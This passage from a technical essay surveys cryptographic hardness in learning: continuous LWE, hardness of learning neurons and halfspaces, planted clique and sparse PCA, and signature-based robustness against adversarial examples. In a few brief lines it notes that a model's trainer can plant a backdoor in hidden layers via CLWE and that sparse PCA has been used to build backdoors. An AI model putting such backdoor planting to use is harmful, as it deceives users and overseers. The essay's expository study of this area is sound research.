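The small LWE example has this structure. Dividing the equation 3s₁ + 5s₂ ≈ 9 by 13 gives the point (3/13, 5/13) with label 9/13. The label of any point (x, y) is approximately 4x + 7y modulo 1, so points with labels near 0 lie close to the lines on which 4x + 7y is a whole number. These lines are perpendicular to (4, 7) and spaced 1/√65, or about 0.124, apart.

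Bruna and colleagues proved that if γ ≥ 2√n and γ/β is at most polynomial in n, an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating worst-case lattice problems within polynomial factors. The result covers both finding w and telling the data from data with random labels. The version without labels is also hard. For γ much smaller than √n, they gave an algorithm that takes time roughly exponential in γ², which suggests that the condition on γ is necessary.

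In 2022 Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan gave a direct reduction from ordinary LWE with no quantum step. It starts like the example, by dividing by q. It then adds a little Gaussian noise to fill the gaps between the grid points, and adds random whole numbers to the coordinates to spread the points into a Gaussian cloud. Adding a whole number to x or y changes 4x + 7y by a whole number, so the label modulo 1 stays the same. Finally, a random rotation hides the direction. The secret must be short, because otherwise the noise added to the points changes the labels too much. However, LWE with short secrets is known to be as hard as the general version.

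A reduction from unstructured learning with errors (LWE) shows that continuous LWE (CLWE) is as secure as unstructured LWE for suitable parameters. Someone who trains a model can use its hidden layers to plant a backdoor.

### What becomes hard to learn

The connection between lattices and learning predates CLWE. In 2006 Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov applied Kearns and Valiant's method to decryption in an early cryptosystem of Regev's, showing that intersections of n^ε halfspaces are hard to PAC-learn for any constant ε > 0. The hard inputs in their result are ciphertexts, while CLWE made it possible to prove hardness for much more ordinary inputs.

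Gaussian mixtures are the most direct case. A mixture picks one of several bell curves at random and draws a point from it. Each layer in the CLWE picture is a flattened bell curve, so the unlabelled data come from a mixture whose components lie side by side. The learner sees random points and must output a function that approximates the density. A learner that succeeded could distinguish the layers from a single Gaussian. Bruna and colleagues proved this task hard for at least about √n components, assuming that worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Gupte and colleagues lowered the number to n^ε for any constant ε > 0, assuming only that LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm. They made most of the secret's entries zero, which lowers γ and hence the number of layers. If LWE takes exponential time, a learner with polynomially many samples needs more than polynomial time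 for about log n components. For any fixed number of components, polynomial-time algorithms exist.

A single neuron can also be hard to learn. In 2021 Min Jae Song, Ilias Zadik and Joan Bruna considered the function

$$f(x) = \cos\big(2\pi\gamma\langle w, x\rangle\big)$$

with Gaussian inputs x, γ ≥ 2√n and polynomially small noise in the labels. Taking the cosine of 2π times each CLWE label produces exactly such examples. They showed that no efficient learner, whatever its hypothesis, can do noticeably better than always predicting the same constant, unless efficient quantum algorithms solve worst-case lattice problems. Researchers already knew that gradient descent fails on such functions, and this result extends the failure to every efficient algorithm. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can approximate f well, so the difficulty lies in finding the weights.

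The neuron result needs noisy labels. In 2022, Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka proved that learning networks with two hidden layers is hard even without noise. The inputs are again Gaussian, the labels are the exact outputs of a ReLU network of polynomial size, and the learner may output any efficient hypothesis with small squared error. They refined a method that Daniely and Vardi had used to extend hardness results from bits to Gaussian inputs. The signs of Gaussian numbers are random bits, and a ReLU network can compute them except when a number is very close to zero, where the construction makes the network output 0. The proof assumes the hardness of learning with rounding, a variant of LWE in which the errors come from rounding each right-hand side to a coarser scale. The known reductions from LWE to this variant require a very large modulus or a limit on the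 number of examples, so at practical sizes the result needs a somewhat stronger assumption than LWE.

Halfspaces with adversarial label noise, where an adversary may choose which labels are wrong, are the simplest rules on the list. The learner is measured against the best halfspace. Stefan Tiegel proved in 2022 that, if worst-case lattice problems are hard, no efficient learner can reach 51% accuracy even when some halfspace labels 99% of examples correctly. An earlier NP-hardness result by Feldman and colleagues had the same percentages but applied only to learners that output a halfspace, while Tiegel's applies to learners that output any efficiently computable hypothesis.

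The proof uses two interleaved sets of layers, one with positive labels and one with negative. A polynomial in ⟨w, y⟩ can change sign between every pair of neighbouring layers if its degree is at least the number of gaps. Any polynomial in the coordinates of y is a weighted sum of their products, so it becomes a halfspace if the learner gets those products as inputs. The number of products grows quickly with the degree, so the proof needs few layers, which the sparse secrets of Gupte and colleagues provide. The polynomial mislabels points in layers far from the centre, but these points are rare.

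The inputs in that hard case are products of coordinates. If the inputs are Gaussian instead, an algorithm can learn to within ε of the best halfspace's error in polynomial time for any fixed ε, but Tiegel showed that the exponent of the running time must grow almost as fast as 1/ε².

### When the noise is too small

Song, Zadik and Bruna also showed that their result does not extend to exponentially small noise, because a polynomial-time algorithm can then recover w from as few as n + 1 examples. The algorithm uses LLL, a method for finding short lattice vectors that Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982.

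In one dimension the attack is simple arithmetic. Suppose two unlabelled points are 0.372 and 0.620. If both lie exactly on layers, they are whole multiples of the spacing, so their ratio must be a fraction of whole numbers. Here it is 3/5, which gives a spacing of 0.124 (or 0.124 divided by a whole number, which a third point would usually rule out). Slight noise might change the ratio to 0.6013, which is close to many fractions with larger terms, so the ratio no longer identifies the spacing.

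In n dimensions, any n + 1 points satisfy a linear relation λ₁y₁ + … + λₙ₊₁yₙ₊₁ = 0, whose coefficients the attacker can compute. Without noise, γ⟨w, yᵢ⟩ equals the label zᵢ plus an unknown whole number kᵢ, so

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(z_i + k_i) = 0.$$

Everything in the equation is known except the whole numbers kᵢ. LLL finds them by treating the equation as a short-vector problem, and ordinary elimination then recovers γw. For the periodic neuron, the cosine determines each label only up to sign, and a slightly larger version of the equation handles the unknown signs.

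LLL only guarantees a vector within an exponential factor of the shortest, so the true solution has to stand out from an enormous number of accidental near-solutions. In n dimensions, this requires labels with roughly n² binary digits of precision. For n = 100 that is thousands of digits, and a standard double-precision number has 53, so rounding alone would stop this version of the attack. The hardness proofs assume much larger noise, around 1/n or some other inverse polynomial. Between these two noise levels, stronger lattice reduction tolerates more noise but takes longer. A designer who adapts CLWE to a model therefore has to treat noise as a security parameter and can't set it to zero to improve accuracy.

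### LWE against the five requirements

LWE easily meets the requirement of quick generation, since an instance is a random matrix plus small errors. The secret vector serves as a trapdoor, and so can a basis of short vectors. Difficulty also grows faster relative to the honest user's work than it does for RSA. Going from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 makes the user's polynomial arithmetic about four times slower and raises the estimated number of operations in an attack from 2^118 to 2^256.

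Regev's theorem gives LWE a clear advantage over factoring on average-case hardness. The advantage is smaller in practice because deployed schemes use structured equations and smaller errors than the theorem covers. LWE has also been publicly tested for less time than RSA. Cryptographers have attacked it since 2005, and since 2016 the Technical University of Darmstadt has published LWE challenges, generated so that not even the organisers know the secrets. The November result shows that structured versions can still surprise researchers after two decades. LPN is a weaker candidate overall because the known reduction from a worst-case problem covers only noise rates extremely close to one half, but its simple arithmetic has made it attractive for watermark codes in language models.

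The definition of LWE also requires the vectors a to be random, so the attacker can't choose them. If the owner of the secret (4, 7) answered a request for the equation with a = (1, 0), the answer would be 4 with an error of at most 1, and a few repetitions with fresh errors would reveal s₁. The periodic neuron has the same weakness. Comparing its outputs at two nearby points reveals how fast it changes in that direction, and n such comparisons reveal w. The hardness of learning from random examples therefore doesn't protect a model behind a public prediction service, where users choose the inputs. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions from LWE that stay unpredictable under chosen queries, but these functions are more complicated than the neurons.

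The learning results also concern labels that would not be useful in a photograph classifier. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of about 150,000 numbers. For a CLWE function on inputs of that size, γ must be at least about 776. A typical input lies at a distance of 155 from the origin, and moving it by 0.0006 along w flips the sign of the cosine. The labels of photographs survive far larger changes. Ordinary training also learns them well, which is direct evidence that they don't hide a pattern of this kind. As with NP-hardness, the existence of hard cases doesn't show that it is hard to learn to classify photographs of cats and street signs.

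Even a model that computed a CLWE function would be easy to fool. Computing the function requires w, so an attacker with a copy of the weights could read w from them and then produce an adversarial example with a step of 0.0006.

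## Could a structure hidden in random data serve as the hard problem?

An LWE instance hides a secret vector in otherwise random equations. Statisticians study many problems like this, called planted problems, in which the task is to find a structure hidden in random data or detect that it is there. The structure is often something a data analyst might look for anyway, such as a tightly connected group in a network or a few variables that rise and fall together, so planted problems look closer to machine learning than arithmetic modulo q does.

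### A clique among a million vertices

A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined by an edge. You can make a random graph by flipping a coin for each pair of n vertices and adding an edge if the coin lands heads. You can then plant a clique by picking k vertices at random and adding all the missing edges between them. The planted clique problem, which Mark Jerrum and Luděk Kučera introduced in the 1990s, is to find those k vertices. The decision version is only to tell a graph with a planted clique from an ordinary random one.

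Random graphs also contain cliques by chance. A given set of k vertices is a clique with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2). Multiplying this by the number of possible sets gives the expected number of cliques of that size. In a graph of 1,000,000 vertices, this is about 130 for cliques of 33 vertices but only about 1/2,000 for cliques of 34, so the largest chance clique almost certainly has 33 vertices. The usual estimate, 2 log₂ n, is slightly too high at this size, giving 40. A planted clique of more than 40 vertices would be larger than any clique likely to occur by chance, and someone with unlimited time could find it by checking every set.

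Efficient algorithms need a much larger clique. Each vertex in the million-vertex graph has about 500,000 neighbours, give or take 500. Planting a clique of 10,000 vertices gives each member about 5,000 more, so the members can be identified by counting neighbours. A clique of 1,000 adds only about 500, which is within the normal variation. An eigenvalue calculation can still find the clique by combining the weak evidence from all the vertices. Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov showed in 1998 that this works for cliques of order √n, which here is 1,000.

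They could also lower the limit by any constant factor. Suppose the clique has 500 vertices. The algorithm tries every pair of vertices in the graph, which takes polynomial time, and keeps only the pair's common neighbours. When both vertices are in the clique, about 250,000 vertices remain and the clique has lost only those two, so its size is again about the square root of the size of the graph.

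*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) reports that no known polynomial-time algorithm finds planted cliques whose size grows more slowly than √n. Clique sizes between about 40 and about 1,000 fall in a statistical-computational gap, where the data determine the solution but no known efficient algorithm finds it.

There is a smaller gap among the chance cliques. A greedy algorithm keeps adding any vertex that has an edge to every vertex chosen so far. Each addition halves the number of candidates, so a million candidates run out after about 20 steps. Richard Karp asked in 1976 whether an efficient algorithm can find cliques larger than log₂ n by even a small constant factor, and Barak describes the question as still open.

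### Why guessing weakens the problem

The guessing trick also works for smaller cliques, but takes more tries. If the clique has 100 vertices, seven correct guesses reduce the graph to about 7,900 vertices, of which 93 belong to the clique. The square root of 7,900 is about 89, so the clique is about large enough for the eigenvalue method. An attacker who picks each vertex at random from the common neighbours of the previous ones gets all seven right about once in 6 × 10^21 tries.

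In general, the number of guesses grows in proportion to log n, and each guess multiplies the work by at most n. The total is n^(O(log n)), or quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (2014) notes that such an algorithm exists for every k of at least 2 log n. In *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences*, Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm (2020) conjecture that no algorithm is much faster for some clique size n^δ with δ below one half, meaning that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to log n.

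Even if they are right, planted clique is a much weaker basis for cryptography than LWE. The million-vertex graph takes about 62 gigabytes to store, and the attack above needs about 2^72 tries, each with a modest eigenvalue calculation. An ML-KEM-768 key exchange sends 2,272 bytes, and the estimated attack on it takes 2^182 operations. Larger graphs don't help enough, because the exponent of the planted clique attack grows only with the square of log n. Doubling that exponent while keeping the clique at the cube root of n requires about 300 million vertices and nearly 100,000 times the storage. ML-KEM gets a similar increase by doubling the number of unknowns.

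The formal definition of a one-way function requires only that every polynomial-time attacker fail, and n^(log n) grows faster than any polynomial. Planted clique could therefore support theorems about cryptography even if nobody would want to use the resulting systems.

### Sparse principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of data points varies most. In sparse PCA, only a few of the variables contribute to that direction. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, studied the detection version. An analyst with n data points of d variables each has to decide whether the data have variance 1 in every direction or whether there is a hidden direction v, with at most k nonzero entries, along which the variance is 1 + θ.

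Up to constant factors, the smallest θ that can be detected is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}} \;\text{ with unlimited time,}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{k^2\log d}{n}}\;\text{ with their efficient test.}$$

Suppose a biologist measures 10,000 genes in each patient, and 50 of them vary together with θ = 0.5. Ignoring constants, about 1,800 patients are enough to detect this by searching through all sets of 50 genes, but there are more than 10^135 such sets. The efficient test, which uses semidefinite programming, needs about 92,000 patients, 50 times as many.

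Approximating the largest variance along a sparse direction is NP-hard for an arbitrary matrix, but the analyst's matrix comes from random data. Berthet and Rigollet therefore started from the planted clique problem, which is believed to be hard on average.

The reduction turns a graph into a table of data. Half the vertices become rows and the other half become columns, so that each pair appears at most once. An entry is 1 if its two vertices share an edge and −1 if they don't. The reduction then multiplies each row by −1 with probability one half. An ordinary random graph gives a table of independent coin flips, which has variance 1 in every direction.

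If the graph has a planted clique, a row that belongs to a clique member has the same sign in all k clique columns. Let v be the vector with entries 1/√k in those columns and 0 elsewhere. The row's component along v is then ±√k, so its square is k, compared with an average of 1 for other rows. About one row in n/k belongs to a member, so the variance along v is roughly 1 + k²/n, ignoring constant factors.

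The known efficient test needs θ to be about k/√n, ignoring the logarithm, but the clique gives a θ of only k²/n, which is smaller by a factor of √n/k. For a clique of size n^(1/2−ε), this factor is n^ε. Any efficient test that improved on the known one by that much would therefore detect cliques that no known polynomial-time algorithm can detect.

The table contains only 1s and −1s, but statisticians usually assume Gaussian data. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) explains that the 2013 result therefore applies only to tests that must work for a whole family of distributions with similarly thin tails. *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (2018) gives a reduction to the standard Gaussian version, but the resulting bounds are not tight when k is much smaller than √n.

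### Evidence from restricted algorithms

Reductions like this one are rare. A typical reduction produces instances with a special form, which aren't natural even if the reduction starts from random ones. Barak complained in 2017 that there were almost no reductions between natural average-case problems, apart from lattice problems. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that nobody knows how to reduce refuting random 4-SAT to refuting random 3-SAT, with somewhat more clauses than variables, although this sounds as if it should be easy.

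The evidence that most planted problems are hard consists of theorems showing that certain families of algorithms fail to solve them. In 1992 Jerrum proved such a theorem for the Metropolis process, a form of random local search, when it is used to find cliques. Later theorems cover broader families of algorithms.

Statistical-query algorithms, which Michael Kearns defined in the 1990s, specify a function of one example and receive its average over the data distribution, with a small error, instead of seeing individual examples. Gradient descent on large batches, PCA and other methods that need only averages work this way. For planted clique, each vertex's list of edges can serve as an example. In the million-vertex graph with a clique of 100, one list in 10,000 belongs to a clique member. This raises the average entry for a clique vertex from 0.5 to 0.50005, an increase much smaller than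 the sampling error of about 0.0005 over a million lists. A query can combine many entries, but *On the Hardness of Signaling* cites a theorem that rules out all statistical-query algorithms for cliques much smaller than √n.

This family does not include algorithms that use exact relations between individual examples. Suppose each label is the noiseless parity of a secret set of input bits. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so averages give almost no information about which set is correct, but Gaussian elimination still finds it easily.

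Sum-of-squares algorithms solve a relaxed version of the problem. A clique can be described by numbers xᵢ that are 1 for members and 0 for other vertices, so that xᵢxⱼ = 0 whenever no edge joins i and j. The algorithm looks for a table that gives an average for every product of up to D of these numbers, rather than for the numbers themselves. The table must be consistent with the equations, and the average of any squared polynomial must be at least 0 if the square has degree at most D. Every clique provides such a table, so the largest clique size that any table allows is an upper bound on the true size. The bound may be too high because there may also be tables that come from no clique. Computing it takes time n^(O(D)).

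The sum-of-squares family includes linear programming relaxations and many eigenvalue bounds. In 2016 Barak and five colleagues proved that, for any constant degree D, the sum-of-squares upper bound on clique size in a random n-vertex graph remains close to √n, even though the largest clique has only about 2 log₂ n vertices. The theorem is about proving that no large clique exists, which could be harder than finding a planted one. Sum-of-squares algorithms also can't reproduce Gaussian elimination.

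Low-degree polynomials are the simplest family to analyse. Let Q be the distribution of random graphs and P the distribution with a planted structure. The degree-D advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}(P,Q)=\max_{\deg f\le D}\frac{\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q f}}.$$

The function f is a test statistic, such as the number of edges. The numerator is how much planting changes its average, and the denominator is how much it normally varies. In the million-vertex graph, a clique of 1,000 adds about 250,000 edges, which is 0.7 standard deviations. A clique of 100 adds about 2,500 edges, or 0.007 standard deviations. Counting triangles, with a correction for the number of edges, gives only 0.0004 for the smaller clique. The ratio generally keeps shrinking for larger patterns as long as k is well below √n.

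Polynomials of degree around log n can also approximate many eigenvalue methods. Researchers noticed that when the advantage stayed bounded at slightly higher degrees, there was usually no known polynomial-time algorithm. They began to treat a low advantage as evidence of hardness, partly because they could often calculate the advantage.

A problem's resistance to all three families of algorithms is closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because the families are related. Matthew Brennan and colleagues proved in 2021 that statistical queries and low-degree tests are almost equivalent under suitable conditions, and the proof of the sum-of-squares bound for planted clique starts from the same kind of low-degree calculation.

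### Algorithms that escape

Gaussian elimination is also the oldest counterexample to low-degree predictions. Buhai and colleagues note that it distinguishes solvable systems of random linear equations modulo 2 from systems with random right-hand sides, even though polynomials of degree proportional to n have an advantage of 0.

*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) studies real-valued data whose points form two perfectly flat, parallel clusters. Each point has a coordinate of exactly 1 or −1 along a hidden direction and Gaussian coordinates in every other direction. Earlier theorems had shown that sum-of-squares and low-degree methods fail unless there are many more points than dimensions, but the LLL lattice algorithm recovers the clusters from only one more point than there are dimensions.

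Adding a little random noise defeats both attacks. In his 2018 thesis, Samuel Hopkins therefore conjectured that low-degree polynomials predict hardness when a constant fraction of the data is replaced with fresh coin flips, the planted distribution stays the same when the vertices are relabelled, and the unplanted data is uniformly random. Justin Holmgren and Alexander Wein showed that the relabelling condition is necessary, because without it an error-correcting code with an efficient decoder is a counterexample.

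In 2025, Buhai and colleagues refuted the general form of the conjecture with a counterexample that meets all three conditions. They planted the values of a secret polynomial over a finite field. Any small set of values looks random, because a random polynomial of degree m takes independent values at any m + 1 points. The advantage is therefore 0 up to degree n^(1−O(ε)), where ε is the noise rate, so the conjecture implied that detection would take nearly exponential time. But the values are in only about log n rows of the graph's table of edges, and an attacker can guess those rows and run a noise-tolerant decoder in n^(O(log n)) time.

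This left open whether the conjecture held for polynomial-time attacks, the case that matters most for cryptographic definitions. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) showed that it does not. The paper assigns each vertex a hidden vector of bits. A random bilinear formula combines the vectors of two vertices into one bit, which determines whether they share an edge. The vectors are chosen so that no small group of them is linearly dependent. Any small set of edges then consists of perfectly independent coin flips, so the advantage is 0 up to a degree proportional to (log n)^(r−1), where r can be any fixed whole number that is at least 3.

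Mao's attack selects about √n vertices and records each one's edges to a small group of reference vertices. It extends every record with products of its bits, then uses Gaussian elimination to check whether the extended records are linearly dependent. In a random graph, they almost never are. In a planted graph, the records without noise outnumber the dimensions of the space they lie in, so they must be dependent. Noise corrupts many records, but including those can't remove the dependence among the others. The attack takes time proportional to the size of the graph and works at any sufficiently small constant noise rate. Mao reached the final construction in discussions with GPT 5.6 and checked the proofs himself.

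Neither result gives a faster way to find planted cliques. Both counterexamples contain algebraic structure that their designers put there, and a planted clique has no obvious structure of this kind. Buhai and colleagues still regard a low advantage as evidence of hardness, but they call for more care. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains detectable after noise, though nobody has found a natural condition that does this. The counterexamples are a more serious problem for a cryptographer than for a statistician, because a trapdoor is also structure that a designer put there, and a low-degree calculation can't rule out an attacker finding the trapdoor by algebra.

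### Cryptography from planted graphs

In 2000 Ari Juels and Marcus Peinado proposed hiding a clique in a random graph, making it smaller than the largest cliques that occur by chance. A random graph of a million vertices already contains about 3 × 10^34 cliques with 25 vertices, so planting one more barely changes the distribution. An efficient algorithm that finds 25-vertex cliques in planted graphs would therefore also find them in ordinary random graphs, and a general version of it would settle Karp's question. If the answer is no, planting a clique is a one-way function. *On the Cryptanalysis via Approximation of Cryptographic Primitives* (2017) reports that Juels and Peinado considered the security of a naive application weak.

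Public-key encryption needs a way to use the hidden structure for decryption. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson found one in 2010, based on the local pseudorandom generators that Daniely and Vardi later used for learning. The public key specifies which few input bits determine each output bit of the generator. The key's owner secretly plants a set of k output bits that depend on only k − 1 input bits in total. To send a 1, the sender runs the generator on a random input and transmits the output. To send a 0, she transmits a random string.

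If k is 20, the owner looks at the 20 planted positions and tries all 2^19 (about 524,000) settings of the 19 input bits. A real output always matches the pattern produced by one of these settings. A random string matches with probability at most one half, because the settings produce at most 2^19 of the 2^20 possible patterns. Repeating the message makes errors rare. The scheme is secure if the generator is secure and nobody can detect the planted set.

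Decryption takes time 2^k, so k can grow only in proportion to log n. But an attacker can search all sets of k outputs in time about n^k, so the scheme's security is at best quasi-polynomial. Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson could make k larger by replacing the generator with slightly noisy linear equations. With little enough noise they no longer needed the planting assumption, but then the scheme looked more like Alekhnovich's encryption from LPN.

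Researchers have since tried other planted structures. In 2023 Andrej Bogdanov, Pravesh Kothari and Alon Rosen planted a different kind of dependent set and proved that low-degree polynomials can't detect it. That year, Damiano Abram and four colleagues used planted graphs to build protocols with messages of only logarithmic length, under a more aggressive assumption. *Low-degree Security of the Planted Random Subgraph Problem* (2024) gives low-degree evidence that a problem of that type is hard. All three papers use the low-degree method in their security analyses. The 2025 and 2026 refutations don't break any of these schemes, but they weaken the main argument for their security. In 2024 a polynomial-time attack recovered the key of an earlier scheme by Péter Hudoba, which was inspired by planted clique in a modified random graph.

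The 2010 paper left open whether the standard planted clique problem could support public-key encryption. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) comes close to showing that it can, with the help of a second assumption. It converts a graph into a system of noisy linear equations modulo a prime, each with only a few unknowns. If the graph has a planted clique, some small group of equations has fewer unknowns than equations, and the key's owner uses this group to decrypt. Without a planted clique, every small group of equations involves many unknowns, and the second assumption is that such systems are hard to distinguish from random ones. An attacker who can't tell whether the graph has a planted clique can't tell which kind of system it produced.

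Chance cliques are the main obstacle, because they would also produce small groups with too few unknowns. To avoid this, Ghosal and colleagues first build a sparser graph, in which each vertex represents a set of ℓ original vertices. They keep only a tiny random fraction of these sets and connect two of them if their union is a clique in the original graph. Any two sets inside the planted clique are therefore connected, while other edges are rare. To make this difference large enough, ℓ must grow with n, so the size of the new graph grows slightly faster than any polynomial in n. The proof therefore has to assume that planted clique resists attacks that take somewhat more than polynomial time, though less than the known quasi-polynomial search.

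The second assumption by Ghosal and colleagues covers every system in which all small groups of equations have many unknowns. Similar assumptions modulo 2 have exceptions. Błasiok, Lou, Rosen and Sudan published easy instances in 2026, using the same family of codes as Mao's counterexample. Ghosal and colleagues choose random coefficients modulo a large prime and know of no counterexample in that setting.

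The planted clique assumption has become more robust. Encryption requires that an attacker be unable to tell whether a clique is present (the decision version), but most people who attack the problem try to find the clique (the search version). In *Planted clique conjectures are equivalent* (2024), Shuichi Hirahara and Nobutaka Shimizu proved that an efficient algorithm for the decision version would yield one for the search version. Ghosal and colleagues therefore need only assume that search is hard.

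### Planted problems against the five requirements

Planted problems are easy to generate. Flipping coins to make a random graph and then adding the planted edges takes time proportional to the size of the graph, and generating data for sparse PCA is just as simple.

Planted clique and sparse PCA are average-case problems by definition, so they avoid the difficulty with NP-complete problems, which may be hard only in the worst case. No position of the planted clique is easier to find than another, because anyone can randomly relabel the vertices. But no theorem like Regev's for learning with errors connects the random graph around the clique to worst-case instances of any problem. The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from planted clique, and the evidence for planted clique is mainly that known algorithms fail and that theorems rule out restricted families of algorithms.

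Whoever plants the structure knows a secret, which is enough to build a one-way function. LWE provides public-key encryption directly, but using a planted structure as the trapdoor for it has so far required either a further assumption or a less standard way of planting.

Planted clique's main weakness is how slowly its security grows with the size of the graph. The quasi-polynomial attack works at every size, so each increase in security requires enormous graphs. Other planted problems can scale better. For example, exhaustive search for a sparse direction with k nonzero entries takes time exponential in k, up to logarithmic factors, and k may be a power of the number of variables. However, a reduction from planted clique can't prove that these problems are more than quasi-polynomially hard, because planted clique itself is no harder than that.

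Theorists have attacked planted clique since the 1990s, longer than LWE has existed. But no widely used system depends on planted clique, so few people have had a reason to optimise attacks for particular sizes, unlike with RSA and lattices.

Planted problems have the advantage of resembling statistical data. Unlike an RSA modulus, a table of patients in which 50 genes vary together could be a real dataset. Barak explains that if enough samples from a statistical model determine its hidden parameters, but no efficient algorithm can infer those parameters from the samples, then one-way functions exist. Any such statistical-computational gap could therefore support private-key cryptography. Sparse PCA is also well suited to hiding things inside a model, because a planted direction can be added to randomly drawn weights. Researchers have already used sparse PCA to construct backdoors.

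## Can a hard problem protect a classifier from adversarial examples?

For some tasks, a hard problem protects the classifier. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, built a classifier that has adversarial examples, but an attacker can't find them efficiently unless they can forge digital signatures. They had to design the task around the signatures, so it is unclear how far the result applies to photographs or speech.

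### Robustness as a game

Cryptographers usually define security through a game between a challenger, who runs the system, and an attacker. The game for classifiers has three steps.

1. The challenger draws training examples from a distribution D and trains a classifier h on them.
2. The challenger draws a fresh input x with its correct label y and gives both to the attacker.
3. The attacker may run h on any inputs and draw more examples from D, and then outputs an input x′.

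The attacker wins if h gives x′ a label other than y and x′ differs from x in at most b positions. The number of differing positions is the Hamming distance between x and x′, and b is the attacker's budget. The classifier may also reject an input as suspicious. Rejecting an altered input defeats the attacker, but rejecting an unaltered one counts as an error, since otherwise a classifier that rejected everything would be perfectly robust.

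The adversarial risk of h is the highest probability with which any attacker of a given kind wins. Garg and colleagues call h computationally robust with risk R if, for every polynomial s,

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b,\,s}(h) \le R + \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where s limits the size of the attacker's circuit and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial. Removing the limit s gives the risk from an unbounded attacker. A hard problem is useful only if this second risk is larger than the first.

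The definition allows any polynomial bound on the attacker, and at a fixed input size a large enough bound permits exhaustive search. In the published version of their paper, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2020) therefore also allow a concrete form, in which no attacker below a stated size wins with probability above R. A deployed model has a fixed size, so it would need the concrete form.

### Inputs that carry signatures

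A digital signature scheme gives its user a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to verify the signatures. Without the secret key, no efficient attacker can sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

The construction starts with any classifier h that has a small error rate α but adversarial examples near a larger fraction β of inputs. Whoever generates an input x for the new task also generates a fresh pair of keys, signs x, attaches the signature and the public key, and throws the secret key away. The label stays the same. The new classifier outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and rejects the input if it isn't.

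An error-correcting code protects the public key. Suppose x is a black-and-white picture and changing 20 pixels is enough to fool h. The widely used Ed25519 scheme has public keys of 256 bits and signatures of 512 bits. Suppose also that the code spreads the key over 10,000 bits, so that the classifier can recover it after any 1,000 changes. An efficient attacker who may change 1,000 bits then has no good move:

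- Changing only the signature leaves the picture as it was, so h still labels it correctly (if it did before).
- Replacing the public key with one of the attacker's own takes more than 1,000 changes.
- Changing 20 pixels requires a valid signature on the new picture under the old key, which is a forgery.

The risk from efficient attackers is therefore at most α plus a negligible amount. The proof is a reduction like Rabin's. To forge a signature under a stranger's public key, a forger asks the stranger to sign one picture, encodes the key, and gives the signed picture and encoded key to a program that finds adversarial examples. The program returns a different picture with a valid signature under the same key. Every ordinary input here already contains an instance of the hard problem, so the reduction doesn't have to disguise one as an ordinary input, which it was unclear how to do for street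 scenes.

The construction also avoids having to hide a trapdoor in a model's weights, because the classifier contains no secret. An attacker who reads all of its code learns nothing that helps with a forgery.

An attacker with unlimited computing power can still succeed. She changes the 20 pixels, then tries 512-bit strings until one is a valid signature for the new picture. This takes at most 532 changes, so her chance of success is at least β. In general, b changes to the content plus one for each bit of the signature are enough. Garg and colleagues assume exponentially hard one-way functions to make signatures very short, but only this half of the theorem needs short signatures, because the protection against efficient attackers also works with long ones.

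A simpler design would use one signing key for all inputs, as if a camera maker signed every photograph. The learner would then need the public key as well as the examples. Garg and colleagues rule this out because, if the learner could receive extra information, it might as well receive a robust classifier. Also, no one could generate examples without the secret key.

Fresh keys solve both problems, but anyone can then sign any picture with a new key, so a valid signature doesn't show where the picture came from. Only the limit of 1,000 changes restrains the attacker, and it counts a bit of the key the same as a pixel. If he could replace the whole key, he could alter 20 pixels, which a person would barely notice, then sign the result himself and pass the check.

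### Classifiers that can't reject

This construction works only if the classifier can reject inputs. If it had to label inputs with invalid signatures, returning h(x) would make the signature pointless, and returning a fixed label would let the attacker force that label by changing one bit of the signature. But a car approaching a traffic sign has to do something even if the classifier rejects the image.

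For such cases Garg and colleagues give a second construction, in which the signature determines the label. An input labelled 1 contains n copies of a valid signature on its content, and an input labelled 0 contains n copies of a random string that isn't a valid signature. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. Error-correcting codes now protect both the content and the key.

With 10,000 copies of the signature in an input, an attacker who may change 1,000 bits can invalidate at most 1,000 of them, which isn't enough to change the label from 1 to 0. Changing a label from 0 to 1 requires forging a signature, so efficient attackers have a negligible chance of success. The classifier makes no errors when nobody attacks it. An attacker with unlimited computing power can replace one invalid copy with a valid signature, changing at most 512 of the input's roughly five million bits.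 This attack works on every input labelled 0, which is half of them, so the classifier's accuracy under attack is at most 50%.

The second construction has a very clear gap between the two kinds of attacker, but its task is even more artificial because the label has nothing to do with what the content shows. The first construction can start from any classification task and keeps its labels.

Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have such a gap. They argue that the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its length, so efficient search could well be much weaker than exhaustive search. However, Marro and Lombardi found that fast attacks came within a few percent of the optimum on the small image networks they tested.

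### Why a gap requires hard problems

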